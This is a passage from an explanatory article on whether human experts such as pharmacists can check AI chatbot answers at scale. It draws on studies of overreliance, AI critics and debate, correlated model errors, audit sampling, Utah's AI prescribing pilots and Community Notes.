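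The experiment doesn't show whether the evidence saved time. People who had the evidence judged fewer sentences an hour than the first group did without it, but they were working on the hardest cases.

### Why a verdict made the help worse

Jain and colleagues showed the AI's work to nine groups of people, each in a different way, and compared them with a tenth group that had no help. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45 percent figure is an estimate based on the study's other averages.

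| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The full output helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong on two in five sentences, these effects nearly canceled out. Quotes without a conclusion were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy.

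People also did worse on the AI's errors when they saw just its verdict and a confidence score, even though the score was low for all of these sentences. A verdict alone did no statistically clear harm. People probably have a reason to stop looking when a conclusion is backed by something, whether an argument or a number. With only quotes, they have to reach a conclusion themselves, and the quotes can be sound even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. On-screen warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent the overreliance, and a bonus of an hour's pay for high accuracy did not reliably make people more accurate.

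Would verdicts be more useful on easier cases? If the rates in the table stayed the same, adding the reasoning and verdict would beat quotes alone once the AI was right more than 74 percent of the time. But once the AI was right more than about 76 percent of the time, it would do better with no person involved. That leaves almost no range in which showing an individual the verdict is the best choice. (The rates would surely shift somewhat on easier cases, so the exact percentages matter less than how close together they are.)

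Evidence can both correct and mislead experts. When dermatologists in a study by Chanda and colleagues started with a wrong answer, they switched to the correct one in 77 percent of cases if they thought one of CORA's citations supported it, compared with 34 percent if they saw no support. But apparent support also led many of them to abandon right answers. A pharmacist's tool might therefore work better if it showed her the passages first and displayed its answer only after she had formed her own.

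The evidence helped less as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool scored 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1 percent. On the uncertain cases, the search results and quotes no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with confidence scores made people less accurate than having no help. The raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, as the AI had been doing for them. The AI's verdicts on the uncertain cases had not improved, so more skilled raters had more to lose by following them.

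Practice may also account for some of the 91.3 percent, because the people who produced it could have taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the unaided group behind the 89.3 percent was new to the task. In the last round, when extra help no longer mattered, sending the uncertain cases to people gave 90.3 percent. A pharmacist is presumably more like the practiced raters than the new ones, at least on questions about medicines, so help that does a lot for an amateur may do little for her.

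### Qualified reviewers, with a clock running

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) timed doctors and counted what they found. CARE is software that checks AI-written summaries of medical records and conversations. It scores each sentence of the original for importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, and highlights the sentence if both scores pass their thresholds. It also flags sentences in the summary that the original doesn't support. The researchers set the thresholds using examples with known errors, so that on average no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions should go unflagged.

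Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries, some with CARE's flags and some without. They highlighted important missing content and then edited each summary.

- Without the flags, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions.
- With them, either the clinician or CARE found 79 percent.
- The clinicians' own share rose to 60.3 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.
- A review took 11.4 minutes without the flags and 11.3 minutes with them.

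So the software brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention in the same time. But in a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags, so the clinicians apparently didn't fix the extra omissions in the finished text. One reason could be false alarms, since fewer than one in five of CARE's omission flags marked a true omission, though the clinicians' own highlights were no more precise. One clinician also mentioned relying less on the flags because they rewrote most summaries from scratch. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study, so they weren't neutral users.

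CARE needs an original to compare the summary with, and a chatbot's answer usually has none. If the woman with the bad back had connected her medical records, a tool like this could have highlighted the blood test that the answer ignored, but it might have highlighted a lot else too. On long hospital records and research articles, CARE had to highlight 62 to 72 percent of the original's sentences to meet its target.

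Time savings are clearer when the expert's task is to find facts in a document. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers copied details from clinical trial reports. When they had an AI's draft entries to check, they took 83 seconds per task instead of 114, and their accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that an AI draft plus human review took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than working by hand. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomized trial, the saving was about 23 percent and could have been due to chance. Accuracy was perfect with and without the AI, so the task was too easy to show whether the AI affected errors.

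Results are more mixed when the expert has to judge a patient's condition. Radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported needing 13 minutes to interpret a CT scan and write the report with an AI's draft, and 26 without it. This is the biggest saving in a diagnostic task, but the researchers didn't test whether the diagnoses were right. The radiologists also mostly disagreed that the AI had pointed out findings they had missed. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found no overall change in the time clinicians spent on a case and no statistically clear gain in accuracy. Clinicians with five years' experience or less seemed to get about a third faster, which fits the pattern among Google DeepMind's raters.

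If the pharmacist gained as much as the researchers who copied out trial details, she would do 37 percent more checks an hour. If she gained as much as the radiologists, she would do twice as many as she does now. With the earlier screen also in place, doubling the speed of checking would cut the number of experts needed for the 40 million askers from 56,000 to 28,000. That saving is large, but much smaller than the one from screening.

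### What happened when peer reviewers got help

Peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication, is fairly similar to checking AI answers and has far larger trials. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at a 2025 machine learning conference, where about half of nearly 45,000 reviews were randomly selected for AI feedback. The AI commented on the draft reviews, mostly asking reviewers to be more specific. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89 percent of the time.

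This kind of feedback adds to the reviewer's work, and clearer reviews don't necessarily catch more errors. The AI rarely commented when a reviewer seemed to have misunderstood the paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested a looser kind of help at another conference. Some reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers, and others could not use it at all. The researchers took papers whose authors accepted either policy and put a random tenth of them under the ban. The conference accepted 27 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer.

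Reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, but nobody measured how long they took. The comparison with reviewers who were banned from using AI is also less clear, because 22.5 percent of those who answered a survey admitted using it anyway. An earlier study described in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that ChatGPT helped reviewers with summaries and phrasing but did not save them time, because they had to verify what it wrote.

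None of these trials measured how many errors the reviewers caught, though reviewers have room to improve. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a full AI review cost less than a dollar per paper and that people surveyed at the conference rated it above human reviews for technical accuracy. Those ratings are opinions about accuracy, although they come from people who know the field.

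Fixing the extra errors an AI tool catches can also use up the time it saves. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35.4 percent of authors who tried an AI reviewer on their own drafts of theoretical papers found gaps that needed more than an hour to fix. A pharmacist paid per prescription checked could see a tool like that as a nuisance, even though the extra time would benefit the patient.

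### Critics and debates

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. They hoped the judge could follow an argument about an answer too hard to check alone. In a simpler approach, one AI, called a critic, lists the faults in another's work. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for computer code, although critics also invented problems. Jain and colleagues point out that CriticGPT beat individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

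Early tests of debate gave mixed results. Debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text the judge could not, so some of the benefit came from the quotes they supplied. It often added little when the judge could see everything. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a one-round debate prevented overreliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people had twice as much to read and ignored it.

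*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps AI judges assess answers to programming and logic problems with known solutions. A critic improved the verdicts in three of five critic-judge pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique brought most of the benefit at a lower cost.

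Nobody has tested whether this carries over to medicine. If it does, a critic is worth the pharmacist's time only if it spots bad answers better than she does, she follows up its objections, and she needs to read only one critique.

Debate can help a lay user judge an AI's answer herself, but probably not reliably enough to leave the pharmacist out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side brought no improvement. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic.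 After the debate, participants were still wrong more than two times in five. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3 percent, which is better but still a poor basis for deciding whether to take a tablet.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A critic can't point out an error that it would have made itself. Suppose a chatbot gets 200 of 10,000 answers about medicines wrong, and an equally accurate AI checker answers the same questions. Wherever the two differ, a pharmacist takes a look. If each is wrong with probability *e*, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, both are wrong on this share of questions:

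*e*² + *re*(1 − *e*)

When *r* is zero, their mistakes are independent and rarely coincide. When *r* is one, they make the same mistakes. The table assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The pharmacist's speed and error rates are the same as in the earlier examples.

| Correlation | Errors the checker shares | Answers sent to the pharmacist | Errors among them | Her hours | Wrong afterwards |
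|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 392 | 196 | 65 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 314 | 157 | 52 | 111 |
| 0.77 | 155 | 90 | 45 | 15 | 174 |

When mistakes are independent, the checker finds nearly every error, but at a correlation of 0.77 it finds fewer than a quarter. The pharmacist couldn't detect this drop from her own work, because in every row half of the answers she receives are wrong. Her employer might prefer the last row because it has the shortest queue.

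The two higher correlations come from research on forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The table only illustrates the problem, because forecasts differ from medical answers and these correlations are based on how far each forecast missed rather than whether an answer was wrong.

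*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their mistakes when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. The second finding suggests that better checkers may not solve the problem of shared mistakes, and a different type of checker may not either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of automatic grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the grader's confident errors. Using one to back up the other brought only small gains.

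The most promising remedy is to give the checker information that the chatbot lacked. A second model that sees only the woman's question may well repeat the first one's omission. With her blood tests and a drug reference, it has a much better chance of catching the omission, even with the same training. Shared errors also affect research on checking tools. In the CARE study, GPT-5 compiled the list of true omissions, and a smaller model from the same family flagged omissions. If both models overlook the same kind of omission, CARE's score won't reflect it.

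### When a machine can check everything

In some fields, software can check every step of an AI's work without an expert. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as computer code. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof and however long it is.

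The same approach works for some properties of software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system. An AI system that can write such proofs lets experts verify far more software per hour, because nobody has to read the proofs.

An expert still has to read what a proof shows and decide whether the proven property, with its limits, covers what users care about. A proof might rule out crashes from memory errors, provided the program does one thing at a time and its input stays below a set size. A program with this property could still give wrong results, or crash on a larger input.

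A formal statement can also fail to mean what its author intended. Suppose a company wants to prove that its software never recommends more than the maximum dose of a painkiller. A programmer writes this in Lean as "the maximum minus the recommended dose is never below zero", using natural numbers. These have no negatives, so Lean counts 3 − 5 as 0. The statement is therefore true for any dose, including a fatal one, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it. An expert in Lean could spot the mistake by reading one line, but it would take a pharmacist to notice that the maximum is too high for someone with poor kidneys.

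Most lay questions have no such checker, because nobody can write down in advance what would make the answer right. To prove that the woman can take both medicines, someone would have to express "safe for her" as a formula and supply premises about how the drugs affect kidneys and how well her kidneys work. Those premises come from trials and blood tests, and a proof could show only that the conclusion follows from them.

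Ordinary software can easily check parts of many answers. It can add up a day's doses of a drug and compare the total with the limit on the label, confirm that a cited law exists, or run a spreadsheet formula on sample data. For a tax question, it can redo the arithmetic and apply the published rates. But if the user's brother gave her $20,000 last year, somebody has to find out whether it was a gift, a loan or payment for work before the software can apply the right rule.

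## Can one expert check serve many users?

When a pharmacist spends ten minutes checking a chatbot's answer to one person's question about a painkiller, the next person who asks the same question still gets an unchecked answer. Her check could serve more people if the company that runs the chatbot stored her verdict and gave it to everyone who asks that question. Alternatively, she could check a random sample of the chatbot's answers, and the company could use her results to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong.

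### Looking up a stored verdict

Fact-checkers already reuse verdicts, because old rumors go viral again and politicians repeat their claims, as *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) explains. Claim matching means finding out whether somebody has already checked a claim. In one approach, software ranks a library of checked claims by similarity to the new one. If the top result makes the same claim, nobody has to investigate it again. These libraries can be large; *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) drew on roughly 150,000 fact-checks.

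Lay users can search such a library through a tipline, a WhatsApp number to which they forward suspicious messages. The first official one opened in India in early 2019, before that year's general election. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks about alkaline foods and COVID-19 and gets a fact-check immediately, because the organization had already written one.

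People send tiplines the claims that are going around. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) sorted the text messages sent to the 2019 tipline into clusters of similar messages. Of 257 clusters that contained a claim worth checking, 93 percent matched at least one message in a collection from public WhatsApp groups. Messages shared more often in those groups were more likely to reach the tipline. A verdict on one of these claims could therefore have helped many people besides the one who asked. But the 93 percent doesn't measure how often a fact-check already existed, and the researchers labeled only clusters with at least five different messages, which favors popular claims.

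### Common questions and the long tail

How much a library of checked answers would help chatbot users depends on how often they ask the same things. Suppose people ask a million different questions about medicines, and the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The *n* most common questions then account for a share of all questions equal to

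(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The table also shows a flatter pattern, in which frequency falls with the square root of a question's rank.

| Answers in the library | Hours to check them at ten minutes each | Share of questions covered | Share covered with the flatter pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 36% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 500 | 60% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 76% | 17% |
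| 1,000,000 | 167,000 | 100% | 100% |

With the steeper pattern, one pharmacist could cover 60 percent of the questions asked by checking answers to the 3,000 most common ones, which would take about four months. The other 997,000 answers would take her 126 years. If the chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day, the 3,000th most common question comes up about every four days and the rarest once in four years. With the flatter pattern, a library of 3,000 answers would hardly be worth building.

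Real questions could follow either pattern. Google has said for years that about 15 percent of each day's searches are ones it has never seen before. The other 85 percent are repeats, but a search counts as a repeat even if it has been made only once before, so a library small enough for experts to check would cover fewer. Searches are also short, whereas a chatbot user can type a paragraph about her back, her tablets and her weekend plans. No one else will type the same paragraph, though many may have the same underlying question.

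Even a library that covers 60 percent of questions may remove few errors, because a chatbot probably does best on common questions that were answered thousands of times in its training data. Suppose it gets 0.5 percent of the common questions wrong and 4.25 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong, but the library covers only 30 of those. If the matching software picks the wrong stored answer once in 200 times, it gives 30 of the 6,000 users an answer to a different question, adding as many errors as the library removes. A library is most useful for common questions that the chatbot reliably gets wrong, since a single correction then helps everyone who asks.

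An expert's mistake spreads just as widely. In the steeper pattern, the most common question accounts for 7 percent of the total, so a wrong verdict on it would mislead about 700 people a day. But because many people share each verdict, the company can check each answer more carefully. If five pharmacists each spent half an hour on all 3,000 answers, the work would take 7,500 hours, which is less than six people work in a year.

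### When the answer depends on the person

A stored verdict works best when the right answer is the same for everybody, as with "Does this vaccine contain mercury?" The answer to "Can I take these two tablets?" depends on who is asking. More than half of the political and legal conversations in Rutgers University's study were about the person's own affairs. A library of stored verdicts could hold the tax rates that many of these people need, but not the facts of their own cases.

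Reuse could make things worse for the woman with the bad back. The reply she received was true for most adults, so a pharmacist who checked it for somebody with healthy kidneys would have approved it. If the chatbot then showed her the same reply with a note that a pharmacist had checked it, she would have more reason to trust it, though it would be no safer for her.

Storing a separate answer for every kind of person soon becomes impractical. If ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the user is pregnant or has kidney disease, there are 1,024 combinations for one pair of medicines. A pharmacist could instead write a small decision tree of screening questions like the earlier one about kidneys. That takes longer than approving a single reply but serves people in different situations.

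Whether an expert's check can be reused also depends on place. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave AI models medical guidance for the wrong region, such as the American edition for a case set abroad, the models' plans followed the correct guidance much less often. An answer that an American pharmacist has approved may therefore need another check before a company reuses it in Britain.

### What a clean sample proves

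An audit sample is a random selection of answers that experts check to estimate a system's error rate. Unlike a library, the sample covers rare questions as well as common ones.

Suppose the experts check *n* answers and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, this chance falls, and it reaches 5 percent when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

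Under the rule of three, if *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If the rate were any higher, a sample this size would contain no errors less than 5 percent of the time. The last column of the table applies the rule to one answer a day for each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health.

| Checks, all clean | Error rate could still be | Hours at ten minutes each | Possible wrong answers a day |
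|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 17 | 1.2 million |
| 500 | 0.6% | 83 | 240,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 40,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of answers checked and hardly at all on the total number of answers. Five hundred checks give as precise an estimate for a chatbot with 40 million daily users as for one with 40,000. Four pharmacists could do the 30,000 checks in a year, so a large company has little excuse for not knowing its average error rate.

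If the experts find errors, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one error, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. One error in 500 checks is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 0.95 percent. In the earlier example of a panel that found 15 errors in 500 replies, the best estimate was 3 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 4.6 percent.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *c*, the limit becomes 3/(*cn*). At a catch rate of 60 percent, 500 clean checks show only that the error rate is below 1 percent. At 34 percent, the catch rate of the dermatologists who used CORA, the limit is 1.8 percent. Extra checks can make up for errors that reviewers miss at random, but not for a kind of error they never notice. If no reviewer thinks about kidneys, even 30,000 checks won't show whether answers are missing kidney warnings.

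False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. A pharmacist who wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct answers would report about 15 errors in 500 correct answers, so the panel's result could have come from a chatbot that made no errors. The company can measure both kinds of mistake by slipping answers it already knows to be right or wrong into the sample.

### Utah's staged pilots

Utah is using staged checks to decide how much freedom to give AI systems that prescribe medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorized its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to ABC News' *Utah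 medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a handover to a person.

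An earlier pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The table compares Nolla's plan with the schedule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
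| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |
| Targets for moving on | Benchmarks without numbers | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events |
| Limit after a clean first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
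| Limit after a clean second stage | 0.3% | 0.6% |

When physicians approve every prescription in advance, their reviews measure how often they agree with the AI, but not how safe it would be alone, because the physicians should stop its worst mistakes before anyone is hurt. If no serious harm occurs at this stage, that is reassuring only about the AI and the physicians together. Two physicians catch more errors than one. If each independently catches 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent. But they may still defer to the AI too readily, which would inflate the agreement rate.

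Passing a 95 percent target on 100 cases is also partly luck. If each patient counts as one case, an AI that physicians agree with 95 percent of the time has a 62 percent chance of reaching the target. If the true agreement rate is 93 percent, the chance is still 29 percent. At 90 percent it falls to about 6 percent, so clearly worse systems usually fail.

When the AI prescribes directly, harm can reach patients and the pilot starts to measure it. If Nolla's 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 get a prescription that nobody approved in advance. Even if none of those 400 is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 133. A physician may not see a bad prescription until the patient has used it for a week. The second stage lasts at least eight weeks, long enough to notice a bad rash but not a problem that takes a year to develop.

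The monthly sample is more informative if Nolla handles more prescriptions. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians review 100, and a month with no errors found puts the error rate below 3 percent. A clean year puts it below 0.25 percent, provided the AI stays the same. With 200 prescriptions a month, they review only 20, and the error rate could be as high as about 14 percent even after a clean month. For a small service, a minimum number of reviews would make more sense than a percentage. The extra reviews of side effects will probably find more problems per hour than the random sample, but they reveal little about the overall error rate and depend on patients reporting what happened.

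Nolla's AI can treat only mild acne, with approved creams and other topical medicines, so its cases are much alike. That may explain why Nolla needs fewer checks than Doctronic, even though it starts treatments, which is riskier than continuing them. Doctronic's list had more than 170 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. Its first 250 patients could average fewer than two per drug, and a good overall result might have come mostly from easy renewals of common medicines.

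The state has since tightened that rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move on. Ten groups would require 2,500 checks in advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including the heart rhythm drug flecainide.

About three months after Doctronic's pilot went live, physicians were still approving every prescription renewal. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk from its AI's disagreements with clinicians as minor to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had supported its application with a study of 500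 urgent-care consultations in which its AI invented no medical details. By the rule of three, up to 0.6 percent of such consultations could still contain an invented detail. The study also did not test prescription renewals, and Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote it.

Doctors' groups object to the whole approach. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, arguing that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. This harm is hard to see in any of the stages. A man whose tablet no longer controls his blood pressure may feel fine and tell Doctronic's AI that the medicine is working, and a physician who reviews the record would have no reason to object.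 The agreement limits how many times he can renew before seeing a clinician, which should shorten the delay. To find out whether patients like him do worse, the state would have to follow their health and compare them with people who renew through a doctor.

Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, complains that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The criticism is fair for an individual patient, since nine out of ten of Nolla's prescriptions may get no review in the last stage. But continuous review would take ten times as many physician hours, and if the AI is already very accurate, the physicians might introduce as many errors as they remove. The small size of the early samples is a stronger reason for more checking. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*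 (2026), also lets the company share de-identified records with state-vetted auditors, who can test its results statistically.

### Writing the standard once

Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet, and leave the grading to software. For the question about the painkiller, one criterion might be "asks about kidney disease or warns people who have it". A pharmacist writes this criterion once, and an automatic grader, usually another language model, can apply it to every reply about those two medicines. HealthBench, a widely used medical test for language models, uses rubrics that physicians wrote.

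Writing criteria for every case takes a lot of physicians' time, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found a way to save most of it. They used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work in which experts summarize medical evidence for doctors. A language model turned its recommendations into criteria and decision trees, then wrote patient cases to match, and software checked both against the original text. The experts' judgment came from the guidance, so nobody had to write a rubric for each case.

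The grader scores each treatment plan from 4, for a plan that follows the guidance or is equally appropriate, down to 1, for a dangerous error such as an unsafe dose. The main experiment ran seven AI models in eight setups, five times each, on 3,200 cases. A pharmacist spending ten minutes on each of the resulting 896,000 plans would have needed 113 years to grade them all.

The grader matched physicians' scores on 89 percent of 200 plans and was within one point on 96 percent. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 200 cases. When it graded a plan again, it gave the same score 98.5 percent of the time, but a grader can be consistently wrong. The grader was also one of the seven models in the test, so it may have missed mistakes that it would have made too.

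The grader most needs testing on dangerous errors. These appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the models' plans, so the 200 plans would include at most about two, far too few to show how reliably the grader detects them. A better test would give it several hundred plans with known dangerous errors.

A rubric also omits whatever its author overlooked. If the pharmacist leaves out kidney function, the grader won't mark down replies that omit it. Experts can find missing criteria by reading a random sample of replies without the rubric, and each criterion they add improves all later grading.

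### When the result stops being true

Reused judgments go out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the American edition of the guidance from December 2025 with the one from September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 topics, 140 of them in medically important ways. AI models did worse with the old version of a changed topic than with no guidance, while the new version raised their scores by 15 points on average. A library of checked answers that nobody updates could similarly do more harm than having none. Each stored answer therefore needs a review date, or a link to its source that triggers a new check when the source changes.

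Audit results can also go out of date when a company updates its chatbot. One pharmacist takes about four months to check 3,000 answers, and by then users may be talking to a different model. Ten pharmacists could finish in a little over eight days. A company can also run its automatic graders on each new version before release, then have experts confirm the result. Small monthly samples can easily miss a bad update. If an update to an AI like Nolla's raised its error rate to 5 percent, a sample of 20 prescriptions would have a 36 percent chance of containing no errors.

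Even if the model stays the same, a chatbot that did well in July may do badly in January, when more people ask about flu. Questions also vary by time of day. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of ChatGPT conversations about health peaks at about one in eight, around 5 and 6 am. An audit that sampled only conversations from office hours would miss many worried people who ask before dawn, and their questions may be different.

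Finding rare but dangerous answers by random checking takes very large samples. If one answer in 10,000 could kill someone, 500 random checks have only a 5 percent chance of including such an answer, yet 40 million answers a day would include 4,000 of them. Thirty thousand checks would probably include at least one, but the reviewers would still have to recognize it. When experts can already name a danger, writing test questions about it takes much less of their time than checking random answers until it appears.

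A low average error rate can also hide a group for whom the chatbot is dangerous. Suppose 2 percent of people who ask about painkillers have poor kidneys, and the chatbot gives wrong answers to half of them but to only 1 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is just under 2 percent. A random sample of 500 users would include about ten people with poor kidneys, and pharmacists who didn't know about their kidneys could miss the pattern. To show that the error rate in this group is below 1 percent, the pharmacists would need to check answers to 300 people with poor kidneys and find no errors. They would have to sample about 15,000 users at random to find that many. If users have connected their medical records, or the chatbot asks about kidneys, the company can pick those 300 directly and the pharmacists can finish in 50 hours.

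## Can a crowd do the experts' work?

Lay people far outnumber pharmacists, and some social media companies have given them work that professional fact-checkers used to do. In 2025 Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States and began relying on volunteers to correct misleading posts. It borrowed the method from Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which started as a pilot in January 2021. If volunteers could check chatbot answers this way, the shortage of experts would matter much less.

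### How a note reaches the public

Suppose a popular post on X claims that anyone who takes blood pressure tablets can safely add a certain painkiller. A volunteer, called a contributor, writes a note saying that the combination is risky for people with poor kidney function, and links to a hospital's page. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Everyone else sees it under the post only if X's software gives it helpful status. Until the ratings are decisive, the note stays in a category called "needs more ratings".

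According to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Community Notes contributors must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and followed the rules. At first they can only rate other people's notes. They gain points when their rating matches a note's eventual status and lose points when it doesn't, and they need five points to start writing notes. A pharmacist who correctly rates a note as unhelpful would therefore lose points if the note ended up with "helpful" status.

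In the pilot, X displayed the note with the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to favor notes from their own political side, so X switched to bridging, which publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

### The arithmetic of agreement

The software counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

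predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

- The overall mean is how favorably people rate notes in general.
- The rater intercept is how generous or strict this rater usually is.
- The rater factor is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor is how strongly the note appeals to one end of it.
- The note intercept is the support that remains after the other terms have explained all they can, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

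The software estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce people's ratings. It has no data on the raters' politics, but Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) point out that the rater factor closely follows political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

Two invented notes have 100 raters each. The overall mean is 0.3, every rater intercept is zero, and each rater's factor is either +1 or −1.

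| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| Raters at −1 who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Share of all raters who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The partisan note's average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If *i* is its intercept and *f* its factor, then

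0.3 + *i* + *f* = 1

0.3 + *i* − *f* = 0

Adding the two equations gives *i* = 0.2, and subtracting them gives *f* = 0.5. The bridging note's averages are 0.9 and 0.7, so its *i* is 0.5 and its *f* is 0.1. The partisan note would win a simple vote, but the formula counts the two sides equally even when one supplies nine times as many raters, and most of the partisan note's support goes into its factor.

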